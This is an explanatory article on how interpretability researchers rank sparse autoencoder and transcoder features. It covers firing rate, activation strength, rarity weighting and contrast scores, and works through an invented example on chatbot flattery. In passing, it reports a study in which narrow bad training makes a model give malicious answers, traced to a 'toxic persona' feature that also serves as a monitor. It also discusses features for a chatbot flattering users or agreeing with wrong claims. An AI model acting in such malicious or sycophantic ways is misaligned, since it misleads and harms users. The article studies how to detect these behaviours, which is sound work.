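# Ranking interpretable model features by importance and novelty: what the criteria measure and where they mislead

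## What an extracted feature is, and why features have to be ranked

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it to later layers. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers represent, but single numbers seldom match anything a person would name. Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list that grow stronger when the text has some property, such as being in Arabic or containing a scientific citation. A feature is one such learned direction, together with a number for how strongly it is present on a given token. Many papers call a feature a "latent".

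Feature extraction tools produce thousands or millions of features, so their users score each one, sort by score and look at the top of the list. Their findings depend on the score they choose, and the scores in use measure quite different things.

### An activation vector as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active features at a time. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ into feature values, and a decoder, which turns the feature values back into an approximation of $x$. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

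$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is a vector of $n$ numbers and $f(x)$ is a vector of $M$ numbers, one for each feature, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the $M$ values to exactly zero and leaves none negative. Some SAEs do this by keeping only the $K$ largest values (TopK), others by zeroing every value below a threshold learned separately for each feature (JumpReLU). A feature is active on a token, or fires, when its value $f_i(x)$ is above zero.

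Column by column, the decoder step is a sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The vector $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of feature $i$. When the feature fires, it adds $d_i$, multiplied by the feature's value, to the reconstruction. If only features 12 and 907 are active on a token, with values 3 and 5, the reconstruction is $3d_{12} + 5d_{907} + b_{\text{dec}}$. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features and a target of 10 to 150 active features per token.

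Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$, where $S$ penalises having many features active at once and $\lambda$ weights that penalty against accuracy. The formula has no term for whether a person can understand a feature or whether the model's output depends on it. (McDougall and colleagues later tune a few of their SAEs on the model's output.) A feature enters the dictionary because it helps to rebuild activation vectors with few features active, and whether it matters for anything else has to be checked afterwards. The reconstruction is also never exact, and a ranking can't include anything the dictionary has missed.

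The size of the dictionary affects what counts as one feature. Leask and colleagues give a toy case with three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can hold nine compound features, such as "blue square", which the sparsity penalty favours because only one has to be active at a time. In real dictionaries, they found, for example, a feature for Einstein that they could break down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The same concept may therefore take up one line of a ranked list or several, depending on the dictionary. Even two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different features.

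### Firing, labels and interventions

The firing rate of a feature is the share of tokens, or the share of documents, on which it is active. These two rates can be far apart, so a firing rate is of little use unless its unit is given. A feature that fires independently on each token with a probability of 1% would fire at least once in about 87% of 200-token documents. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the rate per document. They keep each feature's largest value over all the tokens of a text, and they compare collections of texts by the share of documents in which the feature fires. McDougall and colleagues use the rate per token because they want to penalise features that are active too often during training.

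Activation strength is how large a feature's value is when it fires, usually the mean over the tokens or documents where it is active. Doubling the length of the decoder direction $d_i$ and halving $f_i(x)$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so strengths are comparable between features only if their decoder directions have the same length. McDougall and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length 1 during training. In a dictionary without this constraint, multiplying each value by the length of its direction makes the strengths comparable.

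A label is a short description of the feature, and a language model now usually writes it. In the procedure Jiang and colleagues follow, the model gets 10 random phrases on which the feature fires and 10 on which it does not, and has to name what the firing phrases have in common. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, researchers usually check a label by having a language model mark new texts for the labelled concept and measuring how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values. Even a label that passes this check describes only when the feature fires, not what the feature does to the output.

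Researchers intervene on a feature to learn how it affects the model's output. In ablation, they set the feature to zero or to its average value and measure how the output changes. Setting it to zero replaces $x$ with $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$. In steering, they add the feature's decoder direction to the model's activity at a chosen strength $s$, replacing $x$ with $x + s\,d_i$, and observe what the model does. Ablating to zero changes nothing on a text where the feature is inactive, whereas steering can activate the feature on any text, and at strengths that never occur naturally. The two methods can therefore produce different results for the same feature.

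### Transcoder features, neurons and concept vectors

All of this also applies to transcoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer (the part of each model block that processes every token separately) from that layer's input. Its features are as numerous as an SAE's and carry the same kinds of label, so the sorting problem is the same.

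Neurons, the built-in hidden units of an MLP layer, need no extra training, but for a time researchers mostly gave up on them because one neuron often fires on several unrelated things. Neurons and features still contribute to the model in nearly the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running state, just as a feature adds its value times $d_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model they give figures for, such copies made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. The copies fire more than ten times as often as other features on average, so their share of a dictionary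 depends heavily on whether one counts features or firings.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, which would let people study neurons directly. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called this "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, according to IBTimes UK in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

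Whoever is right, readable neurons would still need sorting. GPT-2 XL, an early and small model, has 307,200 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times. Most matter little on any one token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a newer Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. But many neurons can remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons other models need per token to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons fell.

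Concept vectors are directions that researchers build from examples, for instance by taking the average activation vector on texts with some property and subtracting the average on texts without it. The researcher names each concept beforehand, which keeps the list shorter, but it can still be long. One evaluation that Peng and colleagues discuss starts from 500 concepts. Someone trying to explain one puzzling behaviour with a few hundred such vectors must again choose which ones to examine.

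### More features than anyone can read

Jiang and colleagues use a dictionary of 65,536 features that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained on a single layer of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They found existing labels for 61,521 of the features. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 137 eight-hour days to go through the whole dictionary. A language model reads faster, but Jiang and colleagues use one only after ranking the features. To describe how two collections of texts differ, they sort features by the difference in document firing rate between the collections, write new labels for the top 200 because some existing labels are bad, and have a language model summarise the new labels into at most 10 hypotheses.

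Jiang and colleagues think the 4,015 features may lack labels because Goodfire removed many harmful features. For someone who ranks features to find harmful behaviour, the feature that matters may therefore be missing from the list, even if the score is a good one.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, sorted a much larger dictionary of 2.1 million features from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wanted to know why training the model on narrowly bad data, such as wrong advice about car repairs, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after this training and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 10 that most strongly produced malicious answers while making no more than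 10% of the answers incoherent.

Wang and colleagues number each feature by its place in the first ordering, which makes it easy to see that the two scores disagree. The feature with the strongest control over the misbehaviour, which they call "toxic persona", is number 10, so nine features rose more in activation but had weaker effects on the misbehaviour. The steering test covered only the top 1,000 features, so it would have missed any of the other two million or so that had a strong effect but only a small rise in activation.

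### Four uses of a ranking

People rank features to decide which to read, which to intervene on, which to monitor and which might be discoveries. Each of these purposes needs its own score.

When we use features to read what the model is representing on some set of texts, a useful score favours features that have labels a reader can trust and that account for much of the activity on those texts, or for the difference between them and other texts. A bad pick wastes only a few minutes.

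Choosing features to intervene on requires a measure of importance, meaning how much the model's output depends on a feature. Importance is defined only for a stated output and stated texts, and whether a feature fires is a poor guide to it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that fires reliably on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it has no visible effect on the theme of the text, and strong steering produces the word "school" over and over. Another feature, whose decoder direction points towards "hair", does not fire on hair words, yet steering with it yields fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Few features in their sample both matched their input and affected the output, and steering results became two to three times better once they dropped features with little effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based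 Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set to steer with.

A feature used as a monitor has to activate on the cases of concern and on almost nothing else, including in texts that weren't available when it was chosen. It doesn't need to affect the model's behaviour. The toxic persona feature also works as a monitor in that its activity separated misaligned from aligned models among those Wang and colleagues examined, but they had to test this separately. When the concept is known in advance, a dictionary may not be the right place to look. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which a classifier built on SAE features did no better than one built directly on the model's activations. Shone and Dunlap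 found something similar with single neurons, which detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful when the researcher wants an unknown concept as the answer to a question. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher could not have named the answer in advance, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that the model Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models, and clarifying an ambiguity is a familiar concept. A stronger claim of discovery requires novelty, which means that the feature is absent from a stated reference. That reference may be another dictionary, another model or human knowledge. A feature can be new relative to one of these and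 not the others, and novelty relative to any of them is unrelated to how often the feature fires.

### An invented example

Suppose someone wants to find the features behind flattery in a chatbot and has collected 1,000 flattering and 1,000 ordinary replies. An SAE gives the following results for five features. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Label | Flattering replies in which it fires | Ordinary replies in which it fires | Mean strength when active |
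|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | full stop | 980 | 975 | 4 |
| B | exclamation mark | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| C | praise for the user's work | 300 | 20 | 5 |
| D | agrees with a user who is wrong | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| E | one rare surname | 1 | 0 | 90 |

Each count is the number of documents in which a feature fires at least once, so feature C fires in 300 of the 1,000 flattering replies. Most people who read the labels would pick C and D to investigate, and would probably worry more about D, although it fires in only 6% of the flattering replies. A score is calculated from the numbers alone, without the labels. The five rows also don't show how a reply changes when someone ablates or steers a feature, which takes a separate experiment to measure.

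## Ranking by how often and how strongly a feature fires

The simplest scores need only one body of text and the feature values on it. In the invented flattery example, we would pool the flattering and ordinary replies into 2,000 documents and ignore which kind each one is. The scores then use only the number of documents in which each feature fires and its values in those documents.

### Rate, strength and mass

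Let $N$ be the number of documents, $n_i$ the number in which feature $i$ fires, and $a_i(u)$ the feature's value in document $u$. Four scores follow from these:

$$r_i=\frac{n_i}{N},\qquad m_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{u} a_i(u),\qquad \max_u a_i(u),\qquad n_i m_i=\sum_u a_i(u)$$

We can rank features by their firing rate per document, their mean strength when active, their maximum strength, or their total mass, which is the firing count times the mean strength.

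| Feature | Label | Documents in which it fires | Firing rate | Mean strength | Total mass |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | full stop | 1,955 | 97.75% | 4 | 7,820 |
| B | exclamation mark | 800 | 40% | 3 | 2,400 |
| C | praise for the user's work | 320 | 16% | 5 | 1,600 |
| D | agrees with a user who is wrong | 62 | 3.1% | 6 | 372 |
| E | one rare surname | 1 | 0.05% | 90 | 90 |

Sorting by mass gives the same order here as sorting by rate. Mass is the count times the mean strength, and the counts differ by a factor of almost 2,000 while the strengths differ by a factor of 30. When rates vary this much more than strengths, mass adds little information beyond the firing rate, and features like the full stop rank highest.

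Sorting by mean strength puts the rare surname first. Its value of 90 is far above the next highest, 6, but it comes from a single reply, so we can't tell how much it would vary across replies. Mean strength also depends on the SAE's threshold. If a JumpReLU SAE learns a higher threshold for a feature, the smallest values become zero, so the firing rate falls and the mean strength rises, even though the decoder direction is the same.

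The maximum, which for E is again 90, depends even more on which texts are in the collection. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a feature seemed to be specifically about making bombs, judging by its strongest examples in an open dataset. But when the researchers wrote their own short prompts, a made-up username containing "bombay" reached 114.9% of the highest value in the dataset, and a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" reached 113.5%.

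Scoring a feature on a document also requires combining its values across many tokens. Jiang and colleagues keep the largest value. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features as a vocabulary for text search and got slightly but consistently better results by adding the values, probably because repeated weak activations also carry information. It then takes the square root of each sum, which dampens large totals. A sum grows with the length of the text, so a mass built on sums partly measures which features occur in long documents.

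### Correcting for frequency

A minimum count, such as 10 documents, would remove feature E and leave the other four. But a rare feature may be the one that matters, and a small sample isn't enough to distinguish a rare feature from a useless one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and called a feature dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of the features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Some of these features may only be rare. If a feature has a one in 10 million chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of never firing in such a sample.

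At the other end, a cap removes features that fire too often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, which would be a natural place for the cap. But a cap of 10% of documents would remove feature C, praise for the user's work, along with the punctuation features, even though C might fire on only one or two tokens in each reply where it appears.

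Rarity weighting keeps every feature and gives the common ones less weight. It comes from text search, where the weight of a word in a document is its frequency there multiplied by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) credits the second factor, the inverse document frequency or idf, to Spärck Jones in 1972 and the product, tf-idf, to Salton and Yang in 1973. For features, the weight in document $u$ is

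$$a_i(u)\,\log_2\frac{N}{n_i}=a_i(u)\,\log_2\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The logarithm measures, in bits, how surprising it is to see the feature fire. The first column of numbers below uses it alone, and the second multiplies it by the total mass.

| Feature | Rarity in bits | Mass × rarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.03 | 257 |
| B | 1.3 | 3,173 |
| C | 2.6 | 4,230 |
| D | 5.0 | 1,864 |
| E | 11.0 | 987 |

Ranking by rarity alone reverses the ranking by firing rate, because the logarithm of $1/r_i$ falls whenever the rate rises. The score therefore contains the same information as the firing rate. It also gives the largest weights to the features whose rarity we know least precisely. E fires in one of 2,000 documents, so a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.001% to 0.28%, which corresponds to between 8.5 and 16 bits. For D, which fires in 62 documents, the interval is only about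 4.6 to 5.4 bits.

The product ranks C first and the full stop last, which looks more sensible, but it still depends heavily on frequency. If all features had the same strength, the product would be proportional to $r\log(1/r)$, which is largest at a rate of $1/e$, or about 37%. Feature B fires in 40% of the replies, very close to this peak, and C ranks above it only because C's mean strength is 5 and B's is 3. Ranking a whole collection this way therefore favours fairly common features instead of the most common ones.

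The exact formula matters mostly for features that fire very rarely or very often. Clavié and colleagues use a standard variant, $\log\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}$, which is negative for any feature that fires in more than half of the documents, such as Feature A, which would get −5.4 bits. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) add 1 to the document count and set negative weights to zero.

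Real dictionaries have a small group of features that would dominate an unweighted list. Clavié and colleagues found that features' document frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. They also found a distinct group of features at the top that fire almost everywhere. Han, Park and Seo (2026) found in *Visual Words Meet BM25* that about 0.8% of the active features in an SAE for images fired in most images.

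Rarity weighting works well for telling one document from another. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, ranked the features of a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s. Common, abstract features, such as one labeled "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", dominated the unweighted ranking. Adding the weight moved a feature for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 to the top.

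Yang and colleagues tested rarity weighting by using SAE features to match mathematical problems written in the proof language Lean 4 with the same problems in other proof languages. The score is 1 if the correct counterpart always ranks first, and a counterpart ranked second counts as one half. For the language HOL Light, rarity weighting raised the score from 0.493 to 0.898, compared with 0.539 for the model's raw activations. Without rarity weighting, SAE features did worse than raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons across all their tasks. A random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than raw activations on every task, so the learned features matter too.

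A feature that fires on every candidate doesn't help identify the right one, so a weight near zero is appropriate for matching. The model's output may still depend heavily on that feature.

### Why a firing rate is not a concept's frequency

It is tempting to read a 3.1% firing rate for "agrees with a user who is wrong" as meaning that the chatbot does this in 3.1% of its replies. Suppose the concept occurs in a share $q$ of documents, the feature fires on a share $s$ of those, and it also fires on a share $e$ of the documents without the concept. Then

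$$r = q\,s + (1-q)\,e$$

If a concept occurs in 1% of documents, and the feature fires on only half of those and wrongly on 1% of the rest, its firing rate is 1.49%. About two thirds of those firings are false alarms. The same firing rate could come from a much rarer or much more common concept if the feature detected a different share of the real cases and fired wrongly on a different share of the other documents.

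One reason for a low $s$ is feature splitting, in which several features divide the occurrences of one concept among them. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's assistant persona, cites measurements that put the average at about 1.5 to 3 features per concept. It assumes 2.5 for one group of tokens, so each feature for an essential concept should fire in only about 1/2.5, or 40%, of the samples, and the study uses that as its minimum firing rate. For the words "you" and "I" the minimum is 60%, because they occur about twice in each sample that contains them, which gives the feature more than one chance to fire.

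Absorption has a similar effect. When a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty favours firing only the algebra feature on a text about algebra. The mathematics feature then misses such texts, so its firing rate understates how much mathematics there is. A small dictionary may also have no feature for a rare concept. Templeton and colleagues report a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary has to be to contain a feature for it.

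Surrounding words can also switch features off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded the features active on a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel", then added up to five compatible adjectives, one at a time. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's features should stay active. In 200 such sequences, they found a substantial mismatch between changes in the active features and people's judgement of how far the concept had changed.

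In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features fire on new text. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets on which it fires, including the 10 on which it fires most strongly, and asked a language model to write 10 new texts with the same properties. They didn't give the model a label for the feature, because a bad label could produce the wrong texts. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires.

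One study sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of 1 million for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. It removed features that had too few examples in 2 million tokens or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. Most had high sensitivity, meaning that they fired on a large share of the new texts that should have triggered them. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability in an automated test, 82 fired on half of these texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and firing rate was only −0.06, so a high firing rate doesn't indicate that a feature fires on most of the texts it should.

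Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. This suggests that most of the failures didn't happen because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. Some may still come from the test itself, because features fired less often when the relevant word came very early in the new text.

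Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with 1 million. To check whether differences in how often features fire explained the decline, Tian and colleagues reweighted the features to give every dictionary the same distribution of firing rates. The decline remained, and it also appeared in seven types of SAE on two models. The averages cover only the features that passed the filters, which removed 51% of features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

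The decline in average sensitivity is a minor problem for a ranked list. A fall from 0.93 to 0.86 would lower a firing rate by about 8%, too little to reorder a list in which rates differ by factors of hundreds. A single feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 is a more serious problem, since it fires on only a fifth of the texts it should. Even with perfect sensitivity, a feature's firing rate would not measure how often a concept appears. The sensitivity test uses texts that resemble the feature's own examples, so a feature that covers one piece of a split concept can pass the test and still miss the other pieces.

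### Weighting explanation quality by frequency

Frequent features also tend to be harder to explain. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features with lower firing rates and higher mean strength scored better for interpretability, though the comparison covered only 3,072 features from each SAE. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found almost no crisply interpretable features in the high-frequency band of an SAE for Boltz-1, a protein structure model. Sorting by firing rate or mass therefore puts the features with the least reliable labels at the top.

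The usual way to report the quality of a dictionary hides this. Researchers sample features uniformly, test their labels and average the scores. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected in a 2025 research update that this counts a feature active on every third token no more than one active on every millionth. They imagine an SAE with $M$ features for an activation vector of $N$ numbers. A small group of $N$ features does all the real work of reconstruction and makes no sense to anyone, while each of the other $M-N$ features fires on one specific pair of adjacent words. If $M$ is much larger than $N$, the uniform average is excellent. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by firing rate per token, where $q_i$ is the explanation score of feature $i$:

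$$\bar q_{\text{uniform}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i q_i \qquad\qquad \bar q_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,q_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The uniform average of feature scores can differ widely from the average weighted by how often each feature fires. In a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 features, 9,900 score 0.9 and each fire on 0.1% of tokens, while the other 100 score 0.1 and each fire on 30%. The uniform average is 0.89 and the weighted average is 0.30. The uniform average is the right one for a reader who opens the dictionary at a random entry, but about three quarters of the features active on an average token are poorly explained.

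Smith and colleagues also explain why training permits such features. The sparsity penalty in a standard JumpReLU SAE counts the active features per token, and the average of that count is the sum of all the firing rates, $\sum_i r_i$. An average of 100 active features per token can come from 100 features that are always on or from 100,000 that each fire on one token in a thousand, and the penalty is the same. They therefore added a term that grows with the square of the rate, so that the penalty is in effect proportional to

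$$\sum_i r_i\left(1+\frac{r_i}{r_0}\right)$$

The penalty on a feature is about the same as before if its firing rate is far below $r_0$, and twice as large if its rate equals $r_0$. They chose $r_0$ to suppress features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

The new penalty largely eliminated the very frequent features but slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern across the types of SAE compared, while the weighted averages tended to favour the new penalty over the standard one. Smith and colleagues weren't sure that the new penalty had improved anything. It may only split one frequent, hard-to-interpret feature into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret, and the frequent features may represent something real that nobody has managed to interpret.

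### What very dense features do

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had already found regular patterns among dense features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). In several dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early model, they found the same features among the most frequently active. One grew stronger towards the end of the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, another grew stronger towards the beginning and was active on about 35%, and a third marked the first position and was active on about 30%. They also found pairs of features with nearly opposite decoder directions, which they suspected came from a failure in training.

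Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an artefact of SAE training. They removed the space spanned by an SAE's dense feature directions from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. Dense features therefore reflect something present in the model's own activations on a large share of tokens.

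They also interpret the opposite pairs differently. Because feature values can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most of the features that fired on more than 30% of tokens belonged to such a pair. A ranked list therefore shows one quantity as two entries, each with only part of the total firing rate.

Some dense features have an identifiable function. Several track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, information a model can use on every token. Sun and colleagues found 114 features in a layer near the model's output that promote or suppress words beginning with a particular letter. Of these, 21 were dense, a fifth of all the dense features in that layer. Two other dense features track how uncertain the model's next-word predictions are, and ablating them together made the predictions more certain.

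Labels are least useful for pairs in the middle layers whose meaning seems to change with the text. In one document, one half of a pair was active on facts about casinos and the other on the search for a buyer. In another document, the same halves were active on healthcare and a press conference. Steering with one half often pushed the model's continuation towards the topic that half had marked in the same document. A language model judging the results found 2% to 5% of them unclear when it compared them with examples from the same document, and 53% to 80% unclear when the examples came from other documents. A label written from random examples across many documents would probably be vague or wrong, and the feature would look like noise.

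Dense features also persist in very large dictionaries. Anthropic's researchers examined the 10 densest features in a 30-million-feature transcoder and found plausible interpretations for six, including commas, line breaks and places where a sentence could end. They had expected such features to split into rarer ones in a dictionary of that size. They did not find the pairs of opposite features that are common in SAEs.

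Some dense features may not be meaningful. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of those they studied, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. Removing every feature that fires on more than 10% of tokens would discard the meaningful ones along with the noise. This would probably matter little to someone looking for features related to flattery. But someone looking for features that control the model's output would lose the pair that changes its certainty. They would do better to move the dense features to a separate list and ablate them than to delete them.

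## Ranking by relevance to a goal

The scores so far treat all 2,000 replies as one collection, so they rank the features the same way whatever we want to find. To look for flattery, we separate the 1,000 flattering replies from the 1,000 ordinary ones again and score each feature by how much its activity differs between the two groups. This contrast score requires only two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, without labels or interventions.

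### Contrast scores on the flattery example

Let $p_i^+$ be the share of flattering replies in which feature $i$ fires and $p_i^-$ the share of ordinary replies. We can subtract the two rates or divide them:

$$\text{difference}_i=p_i^+-p_i^-\qquad\qquad \text{ratio}_i=\frac{p_i^++\varepsilon}{p_i^-+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ smooths the ratio, which would otherwise be infinite for a feature that never fires in ordinary replies. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01.

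Two other scores also use the feature's values. Cohen's $d$ takes the difference between the feature's mean values in the two groups, counting zeros where it doesn't fire, and divides it by the pooled within-group standard deviation. ROC-AUC is the probability that the feature has a higher value in a random flattering reply than in a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a feature that does no better than chance and 1 for one that separates the groups perfectly.

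The flattery table doesn't show how much a feature's strength varies, so it doesn't determine these two scores. If we assume that each feature has the same value every time it fires, the strength cancels out and both depend only on the rates:

$$d_i=\frac{p_i^+-p_i^-}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left[p_i^+(1-p_i^+)+p_i^-(1-p_i^-)\right]}}\qquad\qquad \text{AUC}_i=\frac12+\frac{p_i^+-p_i^-}{2}$$

| Feature | Label | Difference | Raw ratio | Ratio with 0.01 added | Cohen's d | AUC |
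|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | full stop | 0.005 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.503 |
| B | exclamation mark | 0.400 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.89 | 0.700 |
| C | praise for the user's work | 0.280 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 0.83 | 0.640 |
| D | agrees with a user who is wrong | 0.058 | 30.0 | 5.8 | 0.34 | 0.529 |
| E | one rare surname | 0.001 | infinite | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.501 |

All five scores move the full stop down the list, which no ranking by rate or mass did, but they don't all put the same feature first.

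The difference puts the exclamation mark first because it counts a percentage point the same at every rate. A feature can't score higher than its rate in the flattering replies, so D couldn't score above 0.06 even if it detected its concept perfectly. Ranking by the difference is reasonable for describing most of what distinguishes two sets of texts, but it is a poor choice for finding a rare, serious behaviour.

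The raw ratio measures only proportional change, regardless of how few documents it rests on, so the surname feature ranks first on the basis of a single reply. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a closely related score to study a model that sorts news articles by topic. They rank features by the share of their activating articles that fall in a chosen class, such as science articles that the model mistakes for business news. On the flattery data, the share of activating replies that are flattering is 50% for A, 75% for B, 94% for C, 97% for D and 100% for E, which gives the same order as the raw ratio. Their tool shows each feature's firing rate next to the score, so a user can spot a feature like E. They note that the score ignores activation strength, although weak activations tend to be noisier. For example, one of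 their features fires most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general.

Adding 0.01 to both rates amounts to adding 10 imaginary replies to each count. This barely changes B and C, reduces D from 30 to 5.8, and reduces E to almost nothing. But C ranks above D only if the constant is above about 0.0027, and nothing about flattery determines whether 0.01 or 0.001 is right. Anyone who uses a smoothed ratio should try several constants and see whether the top of the list changes.

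Cohen's $d$ and AUC also favour common features. Under the equal-strength assumption, a feature that never fires in ordinary replies has to fire in about 24% of flattering ones to reach a $d$ of 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect. To reach an AUC of 0.6, any feature has to fire in at least 20% of flattering replies. AUC depends only on the order of the values, so a single extreme value has little effect on it. A difference in mean activation is more sensitive to such values. If each feature is equally strong in both groups, the mean difference is 1.4 for C, 1.2 for B, 0.35 for D, 0.09 for E and 0.02 for A, so the surname feature, which fires in one reply, ranks above the full-stop feature, which fires in almost all of them.

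With tens of thousands of features, some will also differ between the groups by chance, so the results need to be corrected for the number of features tested. A real difference may still have little to do with flattery. Feature B's difference is real, for example, but many people would say it is only a matter of punctuation.

### Candidate reasoning features that respond to a few words

Ma and colleagues tested how often this happens with features that seem to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had compared texts in which a model works through a problem step by step with texts that contain no such reasoning, and had interpreted the features that differed most between them as reasoning features. But the two kinds of text also differ in wording, since words like "wait" and "let" are far more common in the step-by-step texts.

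The study covers 22 configurations of model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking score, across six open models. The reasoning texts were worked mathematics problems in some configurations and answers to general questions in others, and the comparison texts came from a large collection of general web text. The study took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, kept each feature's largest value in each text, and selected the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$ as candidates. The candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations, so these features separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

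In the first test, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web texts. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, replaced random words with them, inserted short phrases, or inserted tokens together with the words that usually precede them. A feature that represents reasoning should hardly activate in response, because a web text with "wait" in front of it still contains no reasoning.

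In the main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates reacted. This range counts effects as small as a $d$ of 0.2 between the altered and the original texts, and it uses each feature's strongest reaction to any of the insertion methods, which makes a reaction easier to find. Counting only large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, lowers the range to between 23% and 66%. In the older Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of the candidates showed a large effect, though roughly half still showed some effect.

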